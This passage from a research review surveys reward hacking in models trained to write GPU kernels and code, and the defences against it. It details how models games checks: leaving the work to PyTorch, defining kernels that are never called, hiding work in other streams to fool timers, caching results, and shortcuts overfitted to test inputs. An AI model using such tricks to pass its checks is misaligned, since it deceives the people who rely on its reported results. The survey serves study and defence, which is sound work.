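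Experiments mostly support the optimistic theory for random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, with random errors in up to 20 percent of rewards. Average results stayed within one percentage point of training without errors, though the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. However, *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, which tested smaller models on school mathematics, reports that a gap in accuracy remained even with much more computing power. Gupta and Joshi attribute some of the disagreement to differences in training settings, such as a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

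Training can correct for a check's random errors if the error rates are known. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates how often the check flips a reward and adjusts the training signal accordingly. But Gupta and Joshi found no test of this correction, or of a similar one, against errors that a model can learn to exploit. They also found no theory of such errors comparable to the one for random errors.

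Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers using a check with a deliberate, repeatable fault. In one version, the check accepted every answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code and make up its output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a faultless check. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly sound calculations, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent.

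The outcome depended on how common the rewarded pattern was at the start and whether it tended to accompany right or wrong answers. Patterns that went with wrong answers led to collapse if they were common and usually died out if they were rare. The initial false-accept rate predicted the outcome poorly, because collapse could follow even when the rate was very low.

Another fault that Egashira and colleagues studied resembles the tolerance in a kernel test. The check accepted answers within a fixed relative error, 10 or 100 percent depending on the experiment. By about step 50, the model had learned to get close enough that the check accepted nearly all its wrong answers. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, so learning stalled. When they accepted errors on only one side of the right answer, fewer wrong answers passed at first, but the final results were worse.

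Kernel tolerances are far tighter than 10 percent, and a small rounding error is often harmless. The experiment is still relevant because less precise arithmetic is usually faster, so a speed reward favours kernels with as much error as the check allows.

### Where the comparison with repair weakens

Repair tools such as GenProg keep nothing from one search to the next, so the patch that disabled string replacement in PHP didn't make GenProg any more likely to disable a feature in the next program. A trained model keeps what it has learned, so a hack that earned a reward on one task can turn up on others. Hacks can also pass from one model to another. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models trained on worked solutions, 1.2 percent of which contained hacking. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to hack within 100 steps.

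Training can also change a check's false-accept rate even if the check stays the same. For GenProg, the rate depends on the tests and on a fixed way of generating candidates. A model that learns to produce the wrong answers a check accepts will raise the rate, as happened in the arithmetic experiments. A rate measured on a model's kernels before training may therefore be too low after training. But training with a good check raises the share of correct candidates, which makes an accepted candidate more likely to be correct on later tasks. A repair tool with a fixed generator does not improve in this way.

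But a model doesn't always adapt to a faulty check. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP exercises using either the original tests, about three per exercise, or a set of about 105 generated ones. The original tests raised the measured reward by 8.4 percentage points by accepting programs that the larger set rejected. Such programs appeared from the first steps, and their share did not grow over 400 steps or when training continued to 800. On held-out exercises, the model trained with the larger set was only 0.2 points better.

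Zhang audited the disputed programs and found that about half were wrong. The model already made the same mistakes before training. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. No single trick worked on many exercises, whereas in the arithmetic experiments the word "python" worked on every sum. This probably explains much of why the results differed, although Zhang's small models and short runs may also have contributed.

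Kernel hacks include both types. GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut works only for ReLU and similar functions on non-negative inputs, so it resembles the isolated mistakes in Zhang's exercises. Returning the reference's answer from leftover memory works on many tasks, and every success reinforces the same behaviour. Hacks of this second type are the ones training is likely to spread.

Better tests may matter more on harder problems. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated new tests for programming-contest problems, about 4,000 of which originally had five tests or fewer. They report that 7-billion-parameter models trained with the new tests scored 3 to 5 percent higher on three coding benchmarks.

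Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when hacks gain on correct answers under a fixed check. They assume that the check never rejects a correct answer. The ratio of hacks to correct answers then grows whenever this sum is positive:

(h − g) · (g − n) + q ‖h − g‖²

The vectors g, h and n are the directions in which a change to the model most increases the log-probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers respectively. The share of accepted answers that are hacks is q. The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. It can also be negative, in which case learning the task makes hacks less likely relative to correct answers. The second term is never negative and increases with q if g, h and n stay the same, so hacks that are already common tend to become more common.

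Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect hacks from the training record alone, even if it contains every answer, reward and change to the model. If some of the accepted answers were wrong instead of correct, the rewards would be the same, and so would the rest of the record. The proof allows any accepted answer to be wrong, however sound it looks. A programmer who sees a ReLU kernel return its input unchanged can recognise the hack, but only by knowing what ReLU should do, which is not in the record.

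Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers for correctness and use the results to correct the training. In their experiments, this reduced hacks and increased correct answers. For a kernel, an easy partial audit is to compare its output with the reference's on different inputs.

Occasional faultless checks may not be enough once a model has learned a harmful behaviour. Egashira and colleagues mixed faultless checks with their faulty ones during training. When the fault had only held the model back, a faultless check every ten steps was mostly enough. When the fault had caused a collapse, they needed one every second step. In most cases the model still learned the pattern that the faulty check rewarded, but it now combined the pattern with correct answers.

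## What happened when models were trained to write kernels

Published accounts of kernel training describe three kinds of reward hacking:

- A model can avoid the task. The output is right, but PyTorch does the work, and the custom kernel is missing, unused or trivial.
- A model can deceive the measurement, for example by moving its work to a place where the timer doesn't look.
- A model can overfit the tests. Its kernel computes wrong results on inputs that the tests leave out, or wrong results that fall within the tolerance.

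Only test overfitting matches what repair researchers call patch overfitting. Deceiving the measurement resembles the way some patches exploited weak proxies in GenProg's benchmark, such as the PHP patch that made the interpreter exit immediately. Avoiding the task has no counterpart in repair, where researchers welcome patches that reuse existing code, such as GenProg's web server patch.

### Leaving the work to PyTorch

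Baronio and colleagues saw frequent reward hacking when they first tried to train a model with 7 billion parameters. Sometimes the model copied the PyTorch code from the task, or defined its program as an extension of the reference and added nothing. At other times it wrote a broken kernel and added code to run the PyTorch version if the kernel failed.

The reward was 0.3 plus the speedup over PyTorch, so a copy of the reference received about 1.3, while a genuine kernel at half of PyTorch's speed received 0.8. Few models could beat the copy at the start of training. Even QwQ-32B, the stronger model that Baronio and colleagues switched to, averaged only 0.53 times PyTorch's speed before training, with its best result on each task counted and failures scored as zero.

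Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model so that training would have more legitimate successes to learn from, since a hack is reinforced most strongly when every other attempt fails. They also gave zero reward to any program that contained PyTorch's neural network modules or certain Python keywords, such as "try" and "pass", that the hacks relied on. When a task combined a convolution with simple operations such as ReLU, the stronger model still wrote a kernel only for the simple operations and left the convolution, the hard part, to PyTorch. The researchers then banned all of PyTorch's functional operators as well.

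The finished model, Kevin, solved 82 percent of 100 unseen tasks, up from 56 percent before training, and its average speedup rose from 0.53 to 1.10. Baronio and colleagues do not report how often the models hacked, so the separate effects of the stronger model and the stricter rules are unknown.

Later teams mostly trained models to write Triton, a Python-based language for GPU kernels. Every Triton kernel carries a label, and AutoTriton, an early model, received zero reward for code without one. It could satisfy this rule by writing a labelled kernel and never calling it.

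In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added two checks. A program checks that the code actually calls the kernel and uses no forbidden PyTorch operations, and a language model judges whether the kernel does the work the task asks for. They trained Qwen3-8B first on solutions written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1, then by reinforcement learning that gave no reward for code that failed either check. The table shows the percentage of KernelBench tasks each model solved in at least one of ten attempts, with and without the checks on whether the kernel does the work.

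| Model | Single operations, tests only | Single operations, with checks | Short sequences, tests only | Short sequences, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25 | 23 | 56 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 73 | 63 | 65 | 14 |
| AutoTriton | 87 | 57 | 94 | 1 |
| TritonRL before reinforcement learning | 60 | 54 | 67 | 13 |
| TritonRL | 81 | 78 | 77 | 23 |

Woo and colleagues emphasise the results on single operations, where the checks lowered TritonRL's score by only 3 points and AutoTriton's by 30. On short sequences of operations, reinforcement learning with the checks produced more genuine solutions, but the checks still lowered TritonRL's score by 54 points, exactly as much as before the training.

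The examples a model imitated first seem to matter more. A second version of TritonRL learned from GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, instead of DeepSeek-R1. Its gap on short sequences was 12 points before reinforcement learning and 7 points after. These figures count solved tasks, so they don't show what share of all attempts involved cheating.

The table also shows that Claude 3.7 and the untrained Qwen3-8B left work to PyTorch, so reinforcement learning did not create this hack. Fine-tuning can make it more common even without a reward. Woo and colleagues found that KernelLLM, which was trained only to imitate compiler-generated code, produced more invalid kernels than the model it was fine-tuned from.

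### Training with and without a hacking check

In *DR. KERNEL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether hacking harms training. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples from GPT-5. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, giving it up to three turns to write and improve each kernel. A correct kernel earned 1 plus its speedup, with the speedup capped at 3.

One reported hack defines a Triton kernel but never calls it. The same program also skips the real computation when the PyTorch network is in training mode, the default, which makes it look fast. The hacking check therefore runs each program in both training and evaluation modes, records which Triton kernels start, and counts the program as wrong if none do.

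Liu and colleagues trained one model with this check and one without it, and applied the check to both when measuring progress. For the model trained without it, the share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch stopped rising after about 50 steps. The other model kept improving and finished with a much higher share. This is the most direct evidence that hacking can displace learning in kernel training, though it comes from one small model and apparently only one training run with the check and one without.

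A larger version with 14 billion parameters was trained with the check, and its share of hacked kernels on short sequences of operations fell from about 20 percent to 3 percent. On single operations the share was 1.7 percent, compared with about 10 percent for AutoTriton. These rates may be too low, because Liu and colleagues seem to have counted hacks with the same check they used in training, which would miss any hacks it doesn't recognise.

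The definition of a hack greatly affects the measured success rate. According to Liu and colleagues, 30.6 percent of AutoTriton's kernels for short sequences are correct and at least as fast as PyTorch. Woo and colleagues found a correct kernel for only 1 percent of these tasks, even with ten attempts at each. The most likely reason is that Liu and colleagues accept a program if any Triton kernel runs, while Woo and colleagues reject it if PyTorch still does the main computation.

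Liu and colleagues call the programs in between "lazy optimization". In their example, the model's kernel replaced a simple sum and took up 0.014 percent of the GPU's running time. To discourage this, they also rewarded the model for the share of running time spent in its own kernels. They discarded training samples in which this share was below 30 percent, and some of those between 30 and 40 percent. With these changes, many more kernels were at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch. An earlier fix that only stabilised training had not achieved this, which suggests the reward was the main problem.

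### Six ways to avoid writing a kernel

Stronger models avoid the task too. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, found six kinds of hack, all of which leave the real work to PyTorch or make no use of the custom kernel's result:

1. The program calls PyTorch's own operation.
2. PyTorch computes the result, and a custom kernel copies it.
3. A custom kernel adds zero or multiplies by one.
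4. A custom kernel does real work, but the program ignores its output.
5. The kernel sits in a branch that never runs.
6. The program defines a kernel and never calls it.

Their first defence is a reachability analysis. It starts from the program's main class, collects every name used there, looks up the functions behind those names, and repeats this until it finds no new names. If no kernel is among them, the reward is zero. This catches the last hack, and the first if the program contains no other kernel. It misses a kernel in a branch that never runs, because the kernel's name still appears in the code. Liu and colleagues' check would catch that case because it records what the GPU runs. Neither method catches the other three hacks, in which a custom kernel does run.

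For these, Tehrani and colleagues use GPT-5 as a judge. It receives a list of known hacks and can also report kinds that aren't on the list. GPT-5 is also the model they were training, so the judge may have the same blind spots.

The trained model solved 77.0 percent of the tasks on the first attempt, up from 43.7 percent. It beat PyTorch's compiler on 21.8 percent of tasks, up from 14.8 percent. Tehrani and colleagues do not report how often each of the six hacks occurred or test the defences separately, so the improvement is not evidence that either defence works.

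### Deceiving the timer

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the highest hacking rate from a training run. They trained a model on KernelBench's 250 tasks with speedup as the reward. In each prompt, they gave the model two earlier kernels with their measured speedups and asked it to explain why one was faster before writing a new kernel.

KernelBench timed only the GPU's main queue, or stream. In Li and colleagues' first version, 82 of the 250 kernels (32.8 percent) moved work to other streams, which the timer missed. The average speedup appeared to be 18-fold, although the computation was no faster. Instructions in the prompt were not enough to stop this, so Li and colleagues made the timer wait for all streams to finish.

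In another hack, the program returned an object that looked like an array but only stored the inputs. It did the calculation after the timer had stopped, when the correctness check compared the outputs. Li and colleagues, who credit GitHub users with finding this hack, now require the output to be an ordinary PyTorch array with memory already allocated to it. The model also reduced the batch size and other dimensions of a task so that there was less to compute.

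Some kernels stored their results and looked them up by the input's memory address, so a new input at the same address got the old answer. The correctness check should reject that answer, but Li and colleagues report that it was sometimes within the tolerance. Such a kernel gets a misleadingly fast time and also overfits the tests. Li and colleagues test each kernel on 1,000 random inputs instead of KernelBench's five, but the extra inputs don't help on a task where every answer is nearly the same.

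They also added a more general defence, in which a second language model inspects the new kernel whenever the reward jumps, alongside the three most similar cases from a database of known hacks. They also express each reward in standard deviations from the mean and clip it at 1.5. They justify this limit by saying a speedup of 1.5 is already substantial, but the limit applies to standard deviations, not speedups. The training algorithm then rescales the rewards within each group, which can undo much of the clipping.

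After these changes, Li and colleagues reported an average speedup of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42 times. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *CUDA Agent* that Li and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same tasks. Researchers also disagree about what counts as cheating. Li and colleagues present a 64-fold speedup for multiplying by a diagonal matrix as a success, while Lange and colleagues called a similar kernel for the same task cheating. A later section covers independent retests of the CUDA-L1 and Dr. Kernel releases.

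Changing the order of the test can eliminate some hacks. Baronio and colleagues run the new kernel before the reference, so memory holds no correct answer for it to reuse. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside a complete AI system and keeps the timer in a separate process. The kernel cannot alter this timer, which covers work in every stream.

### How much a hack can earn

Each of these fixes blocks a known hack. A cap on the reward also limits how much reward a model can get from an unknown one. The table shows the rewards that five published formulas give for the same four outcomes. One outcome is a hack that passes every check and appears 374 times as fast as the baseline, like GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut.

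| Training run | Compiles but wrong | Correct, as fast as the baseline | Correct, twice as fast | Undetected hack, 374 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | 0 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 374.3 |
| Dr. Kernel, before the running-time term | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5 fine-tuning | 0 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| CUDA Agent | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| AMDKernelVault | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.78 | 2.9 |

Tehrani and colleagues measure speed against PyTorch's compiler, which is usually harder to beat than ordinary PyTorch. The CUDA Agent row is based on the assumption that the kernel has the same speed relative to the compiler as to ordinary PyTorch.

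Dai and colleagues give no extra reward beyond a 5 percent lead over both ordinary PyTorch and the compiler. They introduced these fixed levels because raw speedups favoured easy tasks and let outliers dominate, and they report that the levels worked much better. A hack then earns no more than a moderately fast honest kernel. In the earlier example of one hack, four correct kernels and three failures, the correct kernels would have an advantage of +0.38 instead of −0.37. (CUDA Agent uses a different training algorithm, so this only illustrates the effect of the reward.)

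CUDA Agent also protects its test scripts from changes, blocks PyTorch's functional operators while the kernel runs, and excludes tasks whose output is constant or barely depends on the input. Dai and colleagues go too far in calling the environment "non-hackable". They test each kernel on five random inputs, as KernelBench does, so a kernel that returns its input unchanged would pass as ReLU on any task whose inputs are never negative. The trained model passes on 98.8 percent of KernelBench tasks, but that figure depends on the same kind of test.

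The papers also disagree about whether to give credit for compiling, as the first column of the table shows. Baronio and colleagues dropped this credit because it encouraged wrong kernels. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which describes training for AMD's GPUs, gives 0.4 for compiling, on the grounds that almost-working kernels need some credit when successes are rare. Both concerns are reasonable, and the right choice probably depends on how often the model succeeds at the start.

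### How common each kind is

The published rates are hard to compare because the teams used different models, tasks and definitions. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) also reports rates for AI agents that wrote kernels for a benchmark but were not trained on the results.

| Kind of hack | Where | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the task | AutoTriton, single operations | about 10% of kernels |
| Avoiding the task | Dr. Kernel, short sequences | about 20% of kernels early in training, 3% later |
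| Deceiving the measurement | CUDA-L1, before the timer was fixed | 32.8% of kernels |
| Deceiving the measurement | Agents in SOL-ExecBench | at least 7% of submissions |
| Overfitting the tests | Agents in SOL-ExecBench, reduced precision only | 6.4% of submissions |

*SOL-ExecBench* reports that its checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent. The most common hack was to calculate with less precise numbers than the task required and convert the result back at the end. The error was small enough to pass the correctness test. The hack counts as test overfitting if the task needs the full precision, but in many neural networks the lost precision would not matter. The deceptions in the table include replacing the timing function (3.3 percent), hiding work in other streams (2.5 percent) and replaying stored results (1.6 percent).

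The accounts of Kevin, CUDA-L1, TritonRL, Dr. Kernel and the GPT-5 fine-tuning give no rate for test overfitting, but it was not necessarily rare. A missing kernel is visible in the code, and a better timer can detect a hidden stream, but an incorrect kernel that passes the tests looks like a success until someone runs different tests.

One of Kevin's published kernels shows how hard it is to separate hacks from legitimate optimizations. The reference applies GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. PyTorch computes GELU exactly by default, but Kevin's kernel uses a standard approximation. Many networks use this approximation on purpose, so it is hardly a hack. The inputs to GELU here lie between −1 and 1, where the two formulas differ by at most about 0.00015. That difference is far too small to matter at a tolerance of 10⁻², but at 10⁻⁴ the kernel could fail for inputs near −1.

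### Weak tests in ordinary code

Since the kernel papers don't isolate test overfitting, the best controlled evidence comes from training on ordinary programming problems, where weak tests are common. Zhang cites an audit of two public training benchmarks in which the tests for 25 to 28.5 percent of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes an experiment that added problems with weak tests to a model's training data. Midway through training, the model's accuracy on a separate test set suddenly dropped. The paper attributes the drop to the model learning wrong solutions that the weak tests rewarded. Faulty tests that rejected correct solutions also did harm. Zhang, by contrast, changed only the tests and found almost no difference between training with weak and strong ones. The AceReason experiment also added new problems, so weak tests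 may not explain the whole drop.

Ye and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because they trained models on the same contest problems with the original tests and with new ones. Their system, Themis, creates the new tests in four steps:

1. A language model turns the limits stated in the problem into a program that recognises valid inputs.
2. It writes a second program that generates ordinary, extreme and complicated inputs.
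3. Themis discards invalid inputs and runs a known correct solution to get the right outputs.
4. It selects a small set of tests that expose wrong solutions written by models of different abilities, and adds the longest and shortest inputs.

Themis produced enough tests for 95 percent of the problems when it used the best language model, and those tests exposed 93 percent of the wrong solutions. Ye and colleagues had also tried selecting tests by coverage, or how much code they execute, but the selected tests missed subtle errors. Motwani and colleagues had similarly found that higher coverage did little to improve repairs.

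Part of the 3 to 5 percent gain from training with Themis may come from rejecting programs that are correct but too slow. The original tests accepted such programs, and the new tests include large inputs that expose them. A kernel reward already measures speed separately, so this part of the gain would be smaller in kernel training.

The rest of the method suits kernels well, because the reference implementation can supply the right outputs. *MusaCoder* (2026), which covers training for GPUs from the Chinese company Moore Threads, uses a similar approach. A language model proposes tests with different array shapes, number formats and values, including mixed signs, zeros and extremes, and PyTorch computes the expected outputs. The developers use these tests to filter training examples and later to check kernels. Inputs with mixed signs would expose GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut, as long as at least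 one such test keeps the original shape.

Woo and colleagues tried a simpler change, creating extra training tasks by varying the input shapes. The share of single operations solved rose from 76 to 88 percent for the version of TritonRL that had learned from GPT-OSS, but stayed at 78 percent for the version that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. Each shape formed a separate task, so a kernel apparently still had to work for only one shape to earn a reward. The gain therefore probably came from more varied training, not from stricter tests.

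## Hidden inputs for kernels that passed the benchmark

The accounts of kernel training leave open how many accepted kernels are wrong on inputs that the tests omit. Zhang and colleagues came closest to measuring this in *KernelBench-Verified*, using seven models that they tested but did not train: GPT-5.5, three Claude models, two Gemini models and Kimi K2.6. Each model wrote five kernels for each of KernelBench's 250 problems. The researchers ran the kernels on four versions of each problem's inputs:

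- the original numbers, usually between 0 and 1;
- the same numbers times 3, which can cause overflow and larger rounding errors;
- the numbers times 0.01, which can expose mistakes near zero, such as dividing by a tiny variance;
- the numbers times −1, which exposes shortcuts that rely on positive inputs.

A kernel counted as correct only if it passed on all four versions. The models never saw the last three or any results from them. The reference implementation supplied the right answers, so each new test required little more than a multiplication.

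### The ReLU shortcut and other failures

GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut returns its input unchanged at the tested shape. It passes on the first three versions, which contain no negative numbers, but fails on the fourth, where every correct output is zero and the shortcut's outputs are off by as much as 1.

Zhang and colleagues call this deliberate reward hacking and argue that the model included a proper kernel for other shapes only to pass a check that uses them. The model clearly wrote the code around the test inputs, which it could see in the prompt. Its motive is less clear, because a programmer who took the input range in the prompt as a guarantee might also skip the work for that case and keep a proper kernel for the rest.

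Comparing the kernel's speed with hardware limits, as Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends, would have exposed this shortcut without new inputs. A real ReLU kernel has to move 12.9 gigabytes for this task's array, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the study's H200 GPU. According to the lab, PyTorch's own version takes about 7 milliseconds on the older H100, so a real kernel could be perhaps two or three times as fast, but not 374 times. This check only catches hacks that make a kernel impossibly fast.

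Other failures were more ordinary mistakes. One of GPT-5.5's kernels rescales groups of numbers by their mean and variance, and computes the variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This saves a pass over the data, but if the two quantities are nearly equal, subtracting them loses most of the correct digits. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs but rose to 0.236 on the tripled inputs and 0.089 on the shrunken ones.

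Negated inputs exposed the most failures. Only about 30 percent of those failures also appeared on tripled or shrunken inputs, so these kinds of input seem to catch largely different faults.

### Separating wrong kernels from a slow baseline

Zhang and colleagues also changed the speed comparison. Recent Nvidia GPUs have Tensor Cores, circuits that quickly multiply small blocks of matrices. They can process single-precision numbers in a mode called TF32, which keeps 10 binary digits of each number's fraction instead of 23. KernelBench's PyTorch baseline leaves this mode off, so a kernel that turns it on looks fast, although any PyTorch user could get the same gain by changing one setting.

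*SOL-ExecBench* counted a similar reduction in precision as a hack, but Zhang and colleagues include it in their baseline because practitioners routinely use it. The new baseline changes only how fast a kernel looks, not whether it is correct.

With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speed fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times PyTorch's, and no model's average reached 1. The hidden inputs had a larger effect on single operations, where they lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster baseline lowered it further to 0.90. On short sequences of operations, which often include a matrix multiplication, the faster baseline alone lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs lowered it by only another 0.03.

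The ReLU shortcut alone probably explains over a third of the 15 percent drop in geometric mean speedup that the hidden inputs caused on single operations. Replacing one speedup of 374 among 99 solved problems with a speedup of 1 lowers the geometric mean by about 6 percent.

The table shows how many problems each change affected.

| Affected by | Single operations | Short sequences | Complete networks | All |
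|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster baseline only | 16 | 32 | 5 | 53 (21.2%) |
| Hidden inputs only | 26 | 2 | 1 | 29 (11.6%) |
| Both | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 (2.4%) |
| Neither | 58 | 61 | 43 | 162 (64.8%) |

A problem counted as affected by the hidden inputs if at least one of the seven models had a kernel that passed the original test but failed a hidden one. It counted as affected by the baseline if at least one model's speedup fell by half or more. The percentages are therefore shares of problems, not kernels. The hidden inputs affected 35 problems, which is between 2 percent of the 1,750 combinations of model and problem, if only one model failed on each, and 14 percent, if all seven did.

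Rejecting the incorrect kernels rarely left GPT-5.5 without a solution. For 99 of the 100 single operations, at least one of its five kernels passed on all four versions. GenProg, by contrast, found no new correct patches when Qi and colleagues strengthened its tests.

Average speeds cover only the problems a model solved, so a stricter test can raise them. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, GPT-5.5's average on single operations rose from 0.90 to 1.25, because the stricter check rejected mostly slow kernels.

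### What the hidden inputs missed

After both changes, 453 kernels still passed every test and beat PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, judge whether each kernel did the same computation as the reference by reading the two together. Both judges flagged the same 6 kernels, Claude alone flagged 8 more, and GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34 more. The researchers reviewed the 6 by hand and classed 4 as hacks and 2 as legitimate.

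More than four kernels may be wrong. According to the paper, the eight kernels that only Claude flagged use incorrect algebra, but their errors happen to stay within the tolerance. If so, those eight are also wrong. Most of the 34 differ from the reference only in edge cases, such as how they treat invalid numbers.

The clearest error is in a kernel by Kimi K2.6 for the hinge loss, which measures how badly predictions miss targets of +1 or −1. The reference takes a square array of predictions p, with N = 32,768 rows and columns, and a list of N targets t. It computes:

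loss = average over all i and j of max(0, 1 − p_ij × t_j)

The kernel uses t_i, the target for the row, where the reference uses t_j, the target for the column. It runs 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch, probably because it does all the steps in one pass. A kernel with the right target could also do them in one pass, so the wrong target looks more like a mistake than a hack.

The mistake is invisible on random inputs. With the original inputs, every prediction lies between 0 and 1, so 1 − p × t is never negative and the maximum has no effect. The kernel's answer then differs from the right one by:

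(1/N²) × sum over all i and j of p_ij × (t_j − t_i)

Each prediction is ½ plus a random deviation with a variance of 1/12. The halves cancel because t_i and t_j run through the same list. The deviations are independent and (t_j − t_i)² averages 2, so the sum has a variance of N²/6. The difference between the two answers therefore has a standard deviation of 1/(N√6), or about 0.00001. The check allows an error of 0.001 plus 0.001 times the right answer. The right answer is about 1, so the tolerance is about 0.002, some 160 times the typical error. Multiplying the inputs by 3, 0.01 or −1 doesn't help detect the error, because the predictions remain independent of the targets.

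Suppose that half the targets are +1, and that the predictions are 1 in the columns whose target is +1 and 0 elsewhere. In the reference, the columns of ones contribute 0 and the columns of zeros contribute 1, so the loss is 0.5. In the kernel, the columns of zeros still contribute 1, but the columns of ones contribute 0 in rows whose target is +1 and 2 in the other rows, which averages 1. The kernel therefore returns 1, twice the correct loss. This input is realistic because training is meant to make a network's predictions agree with their targets. A tester has to vary how the inputs relate to each other, as well as the range of each, to find the fault.

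The mistake may be in the reference. The task creates one target for each row of the batch, but PyTorch matches the list of targets to the columns. It raises no error because the array is square.

The other three supposed hacks are more debatable. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for running products, in which each output is the product of all inputs up to that point in the row. The kernel first fills the output with zeros, then stops multiplying as soon as the product is exactly zero. Products of numbers between 0 and 1 quickly become too small for the computer to represent and round to zero, so the kernel skips nearly all the work on such inputs. Larger inputs would only slow it down, although Zhang and colleagues state that they would break it. If the product never reaches zero, the loop runs to the end, and if it does, multiplying by any further finite inputs would still give zero. The kernel's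 speed is overfitted to inputs between 0 and 1, but its answers are right for all finite inputs.

Gemini 3 Flash replaced a normalisation step with a constant, which gives wrong results only if one of 32 clusters is empty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started a recurrent network from zeros instead of the reference's random numbers. The difference fades over 512 steps.

Zhang and colleagues report that regenerating all four kernels with input-blind prompts removed their faults. These prompts left out the function that generates the inputs and gave the model the reference code with the names of the dimensions but not their sizes. This is weak evidence for the method, because the paper describes no comparison with new kernels from the original prompt, which might also have been free of the faults. The hinge-loss mistake in particular doesn't depend on knowing the inputs. The prompts also withhold the sizes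 that a model needs to optimise a kernel for one shape, though the paper defends such optimisation as good practice.

### The dispute over shapes

All four hidden versions keep the original shapes. Zhang and colleagues argue that tests with other shapes would penalise legitimate optimisation. One of GPT-5.5's kernels, which is 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, has a loop that runs over exactly 64 channels. Because this number is fixed in advance, the compiler can write out all 64 steps and keep the intermediate values in the GPU's fastest memory. Both judges flagged the kernel because it ignores any channel after the 64th, but the researchers reclassified it as legitimate. They add that other shapes would not have exposed the ReLU shortcut.

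Other researchers treat a fixed shape as a flaw in the benchmark. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) criticise KernelBench for varying only the input values and not their shapes or memory layout. They took three kernels for each single-operation task and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to look for flaws and write tests to expose them. After checking the tests by hand, they ran them on the kernels from Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer. They conclude that KernelBench overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

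Zhu and colleagues print an example kernel that adds up partial sums from many threads by repeatedly halving the number of threads. They say it reads uninitialised memory when there are more threads than values, but in the printed code, every thread stores a sum first. The code does fail if the number of threads isn't a power of two. With six threads, for example, the first step leaves three sums, and the second adds only two of them.

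The figures of 31 points and 11.6 percent measure different things. Zhu and colleagues count a kernel as wrong if it fails on a shape or layout that its task never mentions, but Zhang and colleagues would accept some of those kernels as specialised. The 31-point figure is also a share of kernels from an early system, while the 11.6 percent is a share of problems.

Several benchmarks now vary the input shape. Lange and colleagues do so in robust-kbench because they want kernels for general use. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips, has 20 public and 80 hidden cases for each operation, which differ in shape, number format and settings. It scores correctness and speed case by case, so a kernel that works for only one shape gets a low score. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) argues that testing only one shape misses common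 faults, such as mishandling the leftover elements when an array doesn't divide evenly into blocks.

Models may also specialise less than the argument for fixed shapes assumes. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), models wrote kernels for ten input sizes and were given the size each time. Up to 78 percent of the matrix multiplication kernels used one of three values for the settings that divide the work into blocks, and an ordinary tuning program found faster ones.

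Testing a kernel on a different input shape can also expose errors that the benchmark missed at the original shape. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) examines a KernelBench task that applies softmax to each row of a matrix. The matrix has 393,216 columns, so a typical output value is about 0.0000025, far below the benchmark's error tolerance of 0.0001. KernelBench therefore accepted a kernel that never wrote half of its output and another that stored every value one place too far to the right. On a smaller matrix, their errors reached about 0.0007, which was large enough to fail.

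The hidden versions would not have caught these kernels. Even with tripled inputs, the largest correct share is about 0.000008, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass on all four versions. The smaller matrix would not have caught them either, because Zhang and colleagues use a looser tolerance of 0.001. Martínez and Sorensen note that even smaller matrices or different inputs make the errors larger.

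Much of the dispute would disappear if every kernel had to come with a list of the shapes it supports and raise an error for all others. The 64-channel kernel could keep its fast loop, since checking the number of channels once beforehand takes almost no time. Testers could vary the shape within the listed range without penalising specialisation.

### Kernels that recognise the test cases

Varying the shape helps less if a model can see which shapes are scored. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) studied this with 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks for Apple GPUs. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each revised a kernel over 10 to 15 rounds, with no instruction to cheat. After each round, the model saw how fast the kernel ran and whether it was correct on a few visible configurations, usually three. A new kernel replaced the old one only if it scored higher on those configurations.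 A configuration that the search never used served as the final test.

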